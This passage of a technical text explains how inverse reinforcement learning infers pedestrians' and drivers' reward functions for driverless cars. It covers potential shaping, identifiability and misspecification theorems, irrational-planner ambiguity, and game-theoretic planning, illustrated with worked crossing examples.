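Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

where Φ is the difference between their value functions. Adding such a term is called potential shaping. In each situation the person gains Φ(s) and loses, on average, the discounted Φ of the situation that comes next. Along a trajectory, each loss cancels the following gain, and only Φ of the starting situation is left. Every plan available to her starts from that situation, so they all gain the same amount.

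Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that if two rewards produce the same policy under the same transition dynamics and discount, they can differ only by potential shaping. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the corresponding result for maximum entropy models. Much of the reward is still undetermined, because v contains one free number for every situation. If a pedestrian can only wait or step out, her reward has two numbers per situation and her behaviour determines one of them.

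Kang explains that the ambiguity arises because a choice shows how much more attractive one action is than another, but not how much of that attraction is immediate and how much comes from its consequences. At one extreme, setting v = 0 gives the reward log π(a | s), under which pedestrians step out simply because they usually do.

This odd reward is good enough for some purposes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that it gives the same differences in value between policies as the true reward, provided that the transition dynamics and discount stay the same. Potential shaping does no harm while cars behave as they did in the recordings. The reward also correctly predicts how people would behave if some of their options disappeared, for instance if the council fenced off part of the kerb.

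### When the cars change

Suppose that when a pedestrian steps out in front of human drivers, they brake and the road clears nine times in ten. Suppose we also change her true reward by adding 1.8 for stepping out and subtracting 2 whenever the road clears. The subtraction averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which cancels the bonus, so recordings of her behaviour can't be used to distinguish the new reward from the true one. This is potential shaping with no discounting, where Φ is −2 for a clear road and 0 otherwise. The two changes may not cancel around a driverless car, because it may not behave as the cars in the recordings did.

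Now she meets a new kind of car, which she knows clears the road only half the time. The subtraction lowers her reward by only 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, but the bonus is still 1.8. A planner using the changed reward would overestimate the value to her of stepping out by 0.8.

To see the effect on her behaviour, suppose that, compared with waiting, a clear road is worth 1.27 to her and a car that doesn't brake is worth −3. With human drivers, stepping out is worth 0.9 × 1.27 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.843, so she does it 70 per cent of the time. With the new car it is worth 0.5 × 1.27 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.865, and the rate falls to 30 per cent. Other rewards fit the old recordings equally well but predict something else:

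| Stepping out in itself | Clear road | Car doesn't brake | Steps out, human drivers | Steps out, new car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (her true reward) | 1.27 | −3 | 70% | 30% |
| −0.9 | 2.27 | −3 | 70% | 22% |
| 0.45 | 0.77 | −3 | 70% | 34% |
| 1.8 | −0.73 | −3 | 70% | 48% |
| 0.843 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 70% |

The last row is the reward log π(a | s), measured relative to waiting. It predicts no reaction to the new car because, with v = 0, the equations for Q and V hold whatever the transition dynamics are. The predicted policy is therefore always the recorded one, and a planner that used this reward would make the same predictions as behavioural cloning, with more computation.

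Watching what she does once the road is clear shows which action she prefers in that situation, but not how much she values being in it.

In general, if a planner uses a shaped reward under new transition dynamics, its error about an action is

γ(E_new[Φ(s′)] − E_old[Φ(s′)])

In the example, the error is −1 − (−1.8) = 0.8. The error is zero for any action to which the new car responds just as human drivers do. A driverless car that yielded exactly as often as they do, in the same situations, would avoid the problem, but a car that negotiates will probably drive differently.

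The numbers in this example are invented, but Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. If the transition dynamics change in even one situation, the old behaviour is compatible with rewards that disagree about which policies are best in the new environment. Skalse and Abate measure how differently two rewards rank policies as a distance from 0 to 1, and they show that for any change in the dynamics, however small, some compatible rewards are a distance of 1 apart.

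One illustration is a grid on which an agent's moves sometimes slip diagonally. Two reward functions both give an average reward of 1 for choosing "right", so they lead to the same behaviour. When the floor stops being slippery, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. Changing the discount factor γ can also make such reward functions lead to different behaviour, because a gain of 0.9 now cancels a loss of 1 in the next step if γ is 0.9, but not if it is 0.99.

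Skalse and Abate also show that the problem comes from averaging over the situations that could follow. A shaping term that depends on the situation that actually follows, Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), leaves the ranking of policies unchanged under any transition dynamics. In the crossing example, this would mean adding 2 to the pedestrian's reward when the road clears, which cancels the subtraction of 2 however often the road clears. But with human drivers, adding 2 nine times in ten has the same average as adding 1.8 every time, so the recordings don't show whether she values stepping out or what usually follows it.

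Some ambiguities in an inferred reward function don't affect a robot's planning. Suppose a pedestrian's reward function includes a bonus for every metre walked towards the far kerb. With no discounting, everyone who eventually crosses collects the same total bonus, so recordings of people who all cross can't reveal the size of the bonus. A car can plan without this information, because the total stays the same however the car drives.

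These theorems describe the worst case. The fourth row of the table describes someone who enjoys stepping in front of cars and is disappointed when they stop, which no sensible analyst would believe. But the second row could be someone who dislikes walking into a road, and the third could be someone who is impatient to get moving. These two rewards predict crossing rates of 22 and 34 per cent, a much narrower range than the theorems allow. So the error may be tolerable in practice if we can rule out implausible rewards, but we can't do that from the recordings alone.

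The error should also take time to appear. When driverless cars first arrive, pedestrians will probably expect them to behave like human drivers, so pedestrians' past behaviour will still be a good guide to how they act. The choice of reward starts to matter as pedestrians learn what the new cars do.

### Watching the same people among different cars

One remedy is to record how the same people behave when the transition dynamics are different. In the crossing example, let A be the worth of stepping out if the car doesn't brake, and let D be the extra worth if the road clears. If the road clears with probability p, the log-odds of stepping out are A + pD. Human drivers give us one equation and the new car gives us another:

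A + 0.9D = 0.843

A + 0.5D = −0.865

The solution is D = 4.27 and A = −3, which matches her true reward. We can predict that she would step out half the time in front of a car that clears the road with probability 0.7, and we can test the model by trying such a car.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that if an experimenter can choose the transition dynamics freely, a few experiments reveal as much about the reward as any amount of behaviour could. Cao and colleagues proved that, under the maximum entropy model, the same person's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

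"Sufficiently different" has an exact meaning. Let E₁ and γ₁ belong to one environment and E₂ and γ₂ to the other. An ambiguity remains if there are potentials Φ and Ψ such that, for every situation and action,

Φ(s) − γ₁E₁[Φ(s′)] = Ψ(s) − γ₂E₂[Ψ(s′)]

As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, a non-trivial solution is a change to the reward that counts as potential shaping in both environments, so neither set of recordings can reveal it. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if every solution to the equation has at least one constant potential. Rolland and colleagues call this condition the value-distinguishing assumption in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A computer can check it easily because the equation is linear. With n situations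 there are 2n unknowns, and the condition holds when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1.

Two environments can fail this test even if they differ. If a new car behaves differently from human drivers after only one action in one situation, and the discount is the same, observing it removes at most one of the n free numbers in Φ. The car has to behave differently in many situations to determine the whole reward. However, a planner needs to know only the parts of the reward that affect its own decisions.

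The main drawback of this remedy in traffic is that it requires people to have the same preferences in both environments. Pedestrians in a city where drivers yield may have different preferences from those in a city where drivers don't. Varying the discount is even harder, because we can't make someone more patient at will. Observing a pedestrian who is late for work doesn't help, because being late probably changes how much she minds each second of delay, which is part of her reward. The cleanest design would vary the cars' behaviour at random at one crossing, but testing how people respond to a car that brakes only half the time would endanger them by driving such a car towards them.

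Even when such data exist, they may reduce the need for a reward function. Rawat and Rust note that models without preferences can predict the effect of a new policy if past policies varied enough. Similarly, if recordings include many kinds of car, a conditional prediction network can learn people's responses directly. A reward function has the advantage of needing less varied data. Two kinds of car were enough in the crossing example because, in the model, log-odds are linear in p. If they aren't linear in reality, the prediction for the third car will be wrong.

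### Assuming part of the answer

If analysts can't vary the cars, they can make an assumption about the reward instead. Economists usually assume that they know the reward for one action in each situation. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, for example, this action is replacing the engine. Suppose we call the action a₀ and set its reward to zero. The equation for R then becomes

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(a₀ | s)

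where the expectation assumes that the person takes a₀. For γ below 1, this has exactly one solution for V, and once we know V we can calculate the reward of every other action. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the result: it is enough to know the average reward in each situation under some fixed policy.

Kang calls this assumption a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is right for the environment in the recordings, but when the cars change, the assumption has to be true. The natural choice for a pedestrian is to set the reward for waiting to zero. If a second of waiting is equally bad everywhere, Φ is constant and does no harm. But a second standing in the road is surely worse than a second on the kerb. Ignoring this difference gives the two places different values of Φ, and the planner will misjudge any car that changes how often people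 end up stranded in the road.

Another option is to assume that people care only about the situations they are in, not about their actions. Kang gives the exact condition for this to work: the reward is identifiable up to a constant if no potential other than a constant makes Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] the same for every action. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on this assumption. It trains a classifier to distinguish recorded behaviour from a policy's behaviour, and builds the classifier from a reward term and a shaping term in the hope of separating them. Kang shows that the separation is guaranteed only if the transitions are also deterministic, the situations are sufficiently connected, and the training reaches an exact solution. Traffic isn't deterministic, since a pedestrian can't be sure whether a car will brake. The assumption about rewards is doubtful too,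 because people mind the effort of running and drivers mind braking hard. An analyst can get around this by including recent acceleration in the description of the situation, but that makes the problem larger.

A reward built from a few features can also be identifiable, because the features link different situations. Suppose human drivers leave the road clear for a pedestrian nine times in ten when she steps out 40 metres ahead of them, and half the time at 20 metres. If a clear road and a car that doesn't brake are worth the same to her at both distances, recordings of her at the two distances give the same two equations as recordings of her with two kinds of car. We could then predict her response to a new car without testing it first. In general, behaviour determines the feature weights if no weighted sum of the features, except the one with all weights zero, is a potential shaping term.

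This is probably the most practical remedy in traffic, since ordinary recordings contain gaps of many sizes. But it depends on the analyst choosing the right features. A car that fails to brake from 20 metres away is more frightening than one that fails to brake from 40. If the features leave this out, the fitted weights will be wrong, and the error may show up only when the new car arrives.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the simplest reward that fits a person's behaviour. They allow the reward to change during an encounter, which makes the ambiguity worse, and then choose a reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the encounter, extending each stretch for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour. They prove that it finds the minimum number of changes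 in reasonable computing time. They also look for the reward that needs the fewest features, using an approximation because the exact problem is hard.

The first method might suit a pedestrian who waits calmly for a while and then loses patience. But the simplest reward may not be the true one. In the table above, the true reward has two non-zero numbers, while the last row has only one. Choosing the reward with the fewest non-zero numbers would therefore rule out the true reward, and could lead to the one that predicts no reaction to the new car.

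### Choosing one reward from the compatible set

Even without extra data or assumptions, a planner still has to act. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides the existing approaches into three groups. Many IRL methods use whichever compatible reward their algorithm happens to find, which works well only by luck. Cautious methods choose the policy that does best under the least favourable compatible reward. Other methods take a weighted average of the compatible rewards.

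Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging, but they find that the usual choice of giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen any data. They construct weights without this bias and work out the average exactly. For the maximum entropy model, this average is log π(a | s), apart from a change of scale.

Their simulations illustrate this by taking behaviour from a 10-by-10 grid and moving to a grid where the arrow actions worked in reverse. The new policies tended to repeat the expert's actions in the places where the expert had taken them. That may be a reasonable default for a robot that has no other information about a task, but it is a poor way to predict a pedestrian, because it assumes that she will keep stepping out 70 per cent of the time even after cars no longer brake for her.

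The cautious approach is clearer for a car, which could plan for whichever compatible reward makes the pedestrian most likely to step out. But if Φ can be any size, some compatible reward puts that probability as close to 1 as we like, and the car would always have to stop. Lazzati and Metelli note a similar difficulty in their setting, where the worst case is infinitely bad unless the analyst limits the size of the rewards. Sensible limits make the approach usable. For example, if we are confident that a clear road is worth between 0.77 and 2.27 to the pedestrian, and that a car that doesn't brake is worth −3, she will step out in front of the new car between 22 and 34 per cent of the time. The car can then plan for 34 per cent, which means braking a little more than it needs to.

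Bayesian IRL could pass this whole range of reward functions to the planner, but more recordings of human drivers would not narrow the range. Every reward function in it assigns the same probability to those recordings, so Bayes' rule leaves the relative probabilities of the reward functions unchanged from the prior.

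## What mathematics says when the person is not rational in the assumed way

The theorems in the last section assumed that people choose by the noisy-rationality formula and know how the cars around them behave. Real pedestrians misjudge speeds, follow habits and look at their phones. An analyst who allows for this has to use the same recordings to infer both what a person wants and how her wants lead to her actions.

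### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns a person's wants into actions a planner. It is separate from the software that plans a robot's path. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R), and it contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. As before, the analyst knows the person's policy π exactly, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

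Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, because for any policy π there is a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. For example, if a pedestrian crosses at wide gaps and waits at narrow ones, every recording of her is consistent both with her wanting to reach the far kerb unharmed and planning well, and with her wanting to be run over and planning badly.

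This is a worse problem than potential shaping. Recordings from sufficiently different environments can remove shaping, but they can't rule out an odd planner, because a planner can specify a separate response to each environment. Bayesian IRL doesn't escape either. To work out how probable the behaviour is under a reward R, it has to sum over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

and the sum has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless we add a further assumption.

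A 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage from a robot that tries to serve the person. Regret is the reward the person loses because the robot didn't follow the best policy for her. Let M be the largest regret any policy could cause under any reward. Then whatever the robot does, some reward compatible with the person's behavior gives it a regret of at least M/2.

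To see why, let R be a reward for which V_max − V_min = M. The candidate rewards run from −1 to 1, so −R is also a candidate. If the robot's policy earns V under R, its regret is V_max − V under R and V − V_min under −R. These add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more. For example, if the robot can only let the pedestrian through or block her, and doesn't know which she wants, tossing a coin minimizes its worst-case regret.

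### Preferring simple explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem this theorem raises. Scientists normally use that preference to rule out explanations that seem complicated, such as a pedestrian who is trying to be run over and always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them, and they point to three simple pairs that fit any behaviour.

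At least three pairs of planner and reward function are provably compatible with a pedestrian's behaviour. The first pairs a reward of zero with an indifferent planner, so she wants nothing and would act the same whatever she wanted. The second pairs a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. The third pairs an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does, so she dislikes each of her actions and chooses it for that reason.

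The three pairs are within a small constant of the simplest possible explanation of the behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the behaviour and takes very little code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A few lines of code also turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three pairs, so none of them is much more complex than the behaviour. The proof is sound, but this step is semi-formal because the constant depends on the programming language and is small only if the language is "reasonable", a term no one has defined.

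Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner in the pair we would all consider sensible gives another pair that fits the same behaviour. The person now wants the opposite and chooses as badly as she previously chose well, so the two minus signs cancel. The program is barely longer.

In the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. It has to contain the exact size of every bias, including how much more an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree across cultures about what counts as a bias, and even one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for centuries without finding one.

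These arguments are weaker than the rest. They show that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that reproduces a pedestrian's behaviour may compute it from her goals and her mistakes. In that case the three odd pairs, which are built from the behaviour, would be slightly longer than the sensible one, and a strict preference for simplicity would lead to the right answer. But a difference of a few lines of code is weak grounds for deciding what someone wants, and the pair with both signs reversed would still be almost as simple.

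### Whether a car that only predicts can ignore the problem

A car at a crossing only needs to predict what the pedestrian will do, and all compatible pairs make the same prediction. So the natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that their theorem matters for household assistants but not for traffic.

We can test the reply on the pedestrian from the last section, who knows that human drivers clear the road for her nine times in ten and the new car half the time. The first row of the table gives her true planner and reward. The others show what an analyst would predict after fitting each pair to the human drivers and carrying it over unchanged. (Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs use people who always do the same thing in the same situation, but they note that the set-up can imitate random choice.)

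| Her planner | Her reward | Steps out, human drivers | Steps out, new car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Likes a clear road | 70% | 30% |
| Indifferent | Zero | 70% | 70% |
| Greedy | Likes whatever she usually does | 70% | 70% |
| Anti-greedy | Dislikes whatever she usually does | 70% | 70% |
| Noisily rational with the sign reversed | Dislikes a clear road | 70% | 30% |

The reply holds in the third column, where cars behave as they did in the recordings and a planner for the car can use any row. It fails in the last column, where the three simple pairs, like behavioural cloning, predict that she won't react to the new car. Recording her with the new car would expose the mistake. An analyst could then patch each pair to fit the new recordings, but the patched pairs would be no better at predicting her response to a third car.

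The bottom row is different because reversing both signs leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged in every environment. A car that only predicts her behaviour can therefore use this pair anywhere. The pair is unsuitable for a car designed to be considerate as well, because the car would infer that braking for her makes her worse off. With the indifferent pair, it would infer that nothing it does matters to her.

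*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, compares such pairs to general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly where general relativity predicts. A physicist can use either theory, since they always make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also always make the same predictions, but they lead to very different outcomes when a machine tries to satisfy those preferences.

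### Preference or belief

Few analysts would model a pedestrian as anti-greedy. A much more common mistake is to misjudge what she wants by guessing wrong about what she believes.

Return to the kerb where people can cross or wait 4 seconds, with a risk of 1 at the wide gap and 2 at the narrow one. Those figures are the risk if the car keeps going. Suppose a pedestrian believes that it will yield with probability q, which would remove the risk. Her log-odds of crossing are then

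4w_t − w_r(1 − q) × risk

The recordings determine w_t, which is 0.635 as before, and the product w_r(1 − q), which is 1.694, but they don't determine w_r and q separately. At each of the two gaps, a pedestrian who thinks that cars never yield and has a risk weight of 1.694 crosses as often as one who thinks that cars yield half the time and has a risk weight of 3.388. The second pedestrian gives danger twice the weight but expects half as much of it, so the product is the same. The two would also cross equally often at any other gap where each still held the same belief about yielding.

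Now let both of them learn how a particular car behaves:

| What they learn about the car | Risk weight 1.694 | Risk weight 3.388 |
|---|---|---|
| It never yields | 70% | 30% |
| It yields half the time | 84% | 70% |
| It always yields | 93% | 93% |

The figures are crossing rates at the wide gap. A car that always yields doesn't need to identify which pedestrian it has encountered. The more a car plans to hold its speed, the more the difference matters, and such cars also most need a model of people.

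The same confusion weakens the remedy of watching people among different cars. That method took the probability of a clear road from the cars' real behaviour, but people act on what they believe, and they may be slow to notice that a new car is different. Suppose the new car clears the road half the time and our pedestrian still thinks it does so 70 per cent of the time. She steps out 50 per cent of the time, and an analyst who assumes she knows the truth will conclude that she doesn't much mind a car that fails to brake. The analyst would then predict that she steps out 26 per cent of the time in front of a car she knows never brakes, when her real rate would be 5 per cent.

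One way to handle this is to infer wants and beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for doing so, which starts from a prior over goals and a prior over beliefs and multiplies them by the probability of each observed action given both. For the kerb it reduces to

P(w, q | data) ∝ P(w) P(q) P(data | w, q)

if we treat the priors as independent. The two pedestrians give the data the same probability, so their relative odds never move from where the priors put them. If the analyst started at even odds, a million recorded crossings would leave them even, and the forecast for a car known never to yield would be 50 per cent, which is wrong for both women. In the case that the paper goes on to compute, the person knows the environment perfectly, so the difficulty doesn't come up.

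*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) estimates the dynamics that a person seems to have in mind and uses them to infer the reward, which makes the inferred reward more accurate. The method assumes that the person acts sensibly given her beliefs, so it treats odd behaviour as evidence of a false belief rather than an odd wish. At a crossing, it may be simpler for an experimenter to ask people how often they expect cars to stop, or to tell them how a car will behave and see what changes.

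### How wrong the reward can be when the model is slightly wrong

No model of how people choose will ever be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which departures from its assumptions each standard model can tolerate.

The assumption that people always choose the best action allows no departures from it, but noisy rationality allows some. Suppose a person doesn't follow the exponential formula but takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. An analyst who assumes the formula will still infer a reward that identifies the best actions correctly. That covers a lot of human behaviour, but a planner often also needs to know how likely each action is. Suppose people cross 70 per cent of the time when crossing is better and 30 per cent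 when it is worse, regardless of the size of the difference. With true weights of 1 per second and 3 per unit of risk, they would produce our original recordings at the two gaps. The fitted model identifies the better option at both gaps, but for a wait of 2 seconds and a risk of 1, it predicts that 40 per cent will cross, when the true figure is 30.

If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones, noisy rationality is robust only to a wrong value of β, and the maximum causal entropy model is robust only to a wrong amount of noise. Neither is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics.

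A year after that paper, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that assuming a discount or dynamics close to the truth does not guarantee an inferred reward close to the truth. They had presumed otherwise in the earlier paper, where they could determine only whether the two rewards were equivalent. The new paper uses the distance between rewards from the last section, which reaches 1 when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders and is about 0.5 for most pairs chosen at random. They prove that if the assumed discount is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same holds if the dynamics the person plans with differ from those the analyst assumes, even for one action in one situation. A false belief about how cars behave is one such difference.

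The errors come from the terms that shaping leaves undetermined. Suppose the analyst's discount is 0.95 and the person's is 0.94. The analyst could add a bonus of 95 for stepping out and a penalty of 100 one step later, which cancel at a discount of 0.95 but leave a surplus of 1 at 0.94. In our units, that surplus is worth 1.6 seconds of waiting, and producing it takes a hidden bonus worth 150 seconds. No sensible analyst would accept such a reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the set still contains the true reward.

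A third result is that, under any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, including noisy rationality, an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can completely reverse the inferred ranking. This happens because people who hardly care choose almost at random. Someone who slightly prefers crossing might cross 50.1 per cent of the time, and someone who slightly prefers waiting 49.9 per cent, so a tiny error in the observed rate can reverse the inferred preference. That could matter to a robot that adopts the inferred reward as its own and maximises it, but it would change a car's forecast of whether someone will cross by only 0.2 percentage points.

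Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions are continuous, as walking speeds are, an arbitrarily small difference between a person and the assumed model can lead the analyst to infer badly wrong weights from any set of recordings. They are still more hopeful, because this person's bias would have to favour precisely the actions that happen to be in the recordings, and they don't expect real people to be like that.

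Their good news requires the log-probability of every action to be strongly concave in the weights, which means that it curves downwards by at least some amount c in every direction. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

(2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, here between the person's choices and the model's, averaged over the situations she meets. A better model of people therefore brings a better guarantee about the reward.

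For example, suppose only the risk weight is unknown at the wide gap. People cross 70 per cent of the time, but the model would predict 65 per cent even with their true weight. If we consider only weights that put the predicted crossing rate between 10 and 90 per cent, c is 0.09 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.35 in the weight. The actual error is 0.23.

Strong concavity fails in the kerb example when both weights are unknown, because at any one gap, raising both weights in the right proportion leaves the crossing rate unchanged, so the log-probability is flat in that direction. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true, and that two sets of weights can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders.

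The two groups reach different conclusions largely because one assumes away the ambiguity that produces the large errors the other finds. Which result applies to a real crossing depends on how much the analyst has already established. With a few well-chosen features and recordings of many different gaps, small mistakes should cause only small errors. For example, if a pedestrian thinks cars yield one time in ten and the analyst assumes she thinks they never do, the inferred risk weight is 1.69 instead of 1.88. For a car she knows will never yield, the forecast is then 70 per cent instead of 66.

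Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The researchers then inferred where the players were trying to land, using models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation policy itself. The error shrank smoothly as the model got closer to the imitation policy. This is encouraging, but an analyst modeling people at a crossing doesn't have the right answer to blend into the model.

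### Modelling the mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from behaviour alone. An analyst needs to write some of these assumptions down, and the available methods differ in which ones they use.

The most direct approach is to name a bias and build it into the planner. Skalse and Abate cite 2016 work by Evans and colleagues on people who discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about the immediate future. A pedestrian with this bias may intend to walk on to the traffic lights, then change her mind when she sees a gap in the traffic. Singh and colleagues did the same in 2018 for people who are sensitive to risk.

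A known bias can even make a person's reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole, with two possible prizes. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever prize is larger, so an observer can't tell from its move which one it prefers. An optimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the prize it prefers. Likewise, if a gap in traffic is so tight that any rational pedestrian would wait, only the optimists reveal how much of a hurry they are in. But the analyst has to know that they are optimists, because otherwise they look like people who don't mind being hit.

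Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do this from demonstrations on a range of similar tasks and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. The theorem implies that some such knowledge is unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two forms it can take. The analyst can start from a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the data, which assumes that people are not too far from rational, or can use tasks where the reward is already known. For traffic, the analyst might pay volunteers for fast crossings in a simulator, fine them for conflicts, and study how they fall short of the best score. The resulting planner would be useful on a real street only if people make the same mistakes there and the volunteers cared about the money and little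 else.

Inattention may be the most important bias at a crossing. Suppose one pedestrian in five walks out without looking, and the rest behave as in our original recordings. Then 76 per cent cross at the wide gap and 44 per cent at the narrow one. A noisily rational model fits these figures exactly, with a risk weight of 1.39 instead of 1.69. At a much tighter gap, with a risk of 4, it predicts that 5 per cent will step out, but 21 per cent do, nearly all without seeing the car. The model is therefore most wrong where a mistake is most dangerous. It also leaves out the remedy of sounding a horn, which would stop someone who hasn't looked but not someone who has looked and doesn't care.

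Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans as if only some of the objects on the road existed. The probability that the driver attends to a set of objects C in situation s is

P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, C) − |C| + Σ λᵢφᵢ(s, C))

V(s, C) is how well the driver would really do after planning with only the objects in C in mind, and |C| is the number of those objects, which matters because each one takes effort to track. The last term represents habits. If φ counts the patches of ice in C, a driver with a negative λ tends to overlook ice. The method looks for the values of λ that make the recorded driving most probable, summing over every set of objects the driver might have noticed.

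Banerjee and colleagues tested the attention method on simulated drivers. On a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, it recovered the attention habits of 1,000 drivers well for ice and cones. It did less well for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers attended to them whatever their habits. The researchers also fitted an IRL method to the trajectories of a driver who overlooked ice. This method could adjust the driver's liking for ice, the randomness of the driver's choices and the discount on future rewards, but it still fitted badly. The original driver used two patches of ice about equally, while the fitted one used mainly the first and sometimes missed the goal. In ten scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, the attention method recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each.

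The method assumes that the analyst can list the possible habits in advance and that drivers choose what to attend to once, at the start. A pedestrian who looks up from her phone halfway across the road breaks the second assumption. The method also takes the reward as known and infers part of the planner, the reverse of ordinary IRL. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring the two together to future work. A car's cameras could help by showing which way a pedestrian is facing, but the analyst would still have to assume that someone looking at a phone hasn't noticed the car.

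## How a robot plans with the inferred reward when goals conflict

A car with a usable estimate of a pedestrian's reward function still has to choose how to approach her when each one's best choice depends on the other's.

Sadigh describes the full problem as a game between a robot and a human. The state is s = (x, θ_R, θ_H), where x is the physical situation, such as positions and speeds, and θ_R and θ_H are the weights in the robot's and the human's reward functions. Both players see x, but each knows only their own weights. At every step, both act, the situation changes, and each receives a reward that depends on x and both actions. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player would gain by changing only their own.

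Sadigh gives two reasons for not solving this game. First, solving it takes too much computation even if positions and actions are discrete, and she knew of no method for continuous ones. Second, people don't compute equilibria when they drive or cross a road, so the solution may predict their behavior badly. A game can also have several equilibria, and it isn't clear which one the robot should assume.

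### Planning through the person's best response

Sadigh's substitute makes three simplifications. The robot fits θ_H beforehand from recordings and then treats it as exact. It uses model predictive control, which means it plans only a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. It also assumes that the person takes its plan as fixed and responds in the way that is best for her. This makes the interaction a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower best-responds.

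The person can't read the robot's plan, so she would have to extrapolate it from what the robot has done so far. Sadigh assumes that over a short horizon she extrapolates correctly. Her response to a plan u_R is then

u_H*(x₀, u_R) = arg max R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H), over all u_H

and the robot chooses

u_R* = arg max R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R)), over all u_R

Unlike the fixed forecast of a moving-obstacle planner, u_H* changes with every plan the robot considers.

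To improve a plan step by step, the robot needs the gradient of its own reward:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan, and the second is the effect that comes through her response. The difficult part is ∂u_H*/∂u_R, because u_H* is the result of an optimisation and has no formula. Sadigh gets around this with implicit differentiation. At her best response, no small change to her own controls would help her, so

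∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 at u_H = u_H*(x₀, u_R)

This holds for every u_R, so we can differentiate both sides with respect to u_R:

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

and therefore

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The last factor measures how much the robot's move changes what she would like to do. The inverse measures how readily she changes her action, because a sharply curved reward falls quickly as she departs from the action she prefers. A standard optimiser can use this gradient to find a plan in close to real time.

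For example, suppose a robot car pulls in front of a driver. Let r be the robot's speed and h the driver's, in metres per second. The driver would like to go at 30, but cares more about matching the car in front:

R_H = −½(h − 30)² − (3/2)(h − r)²

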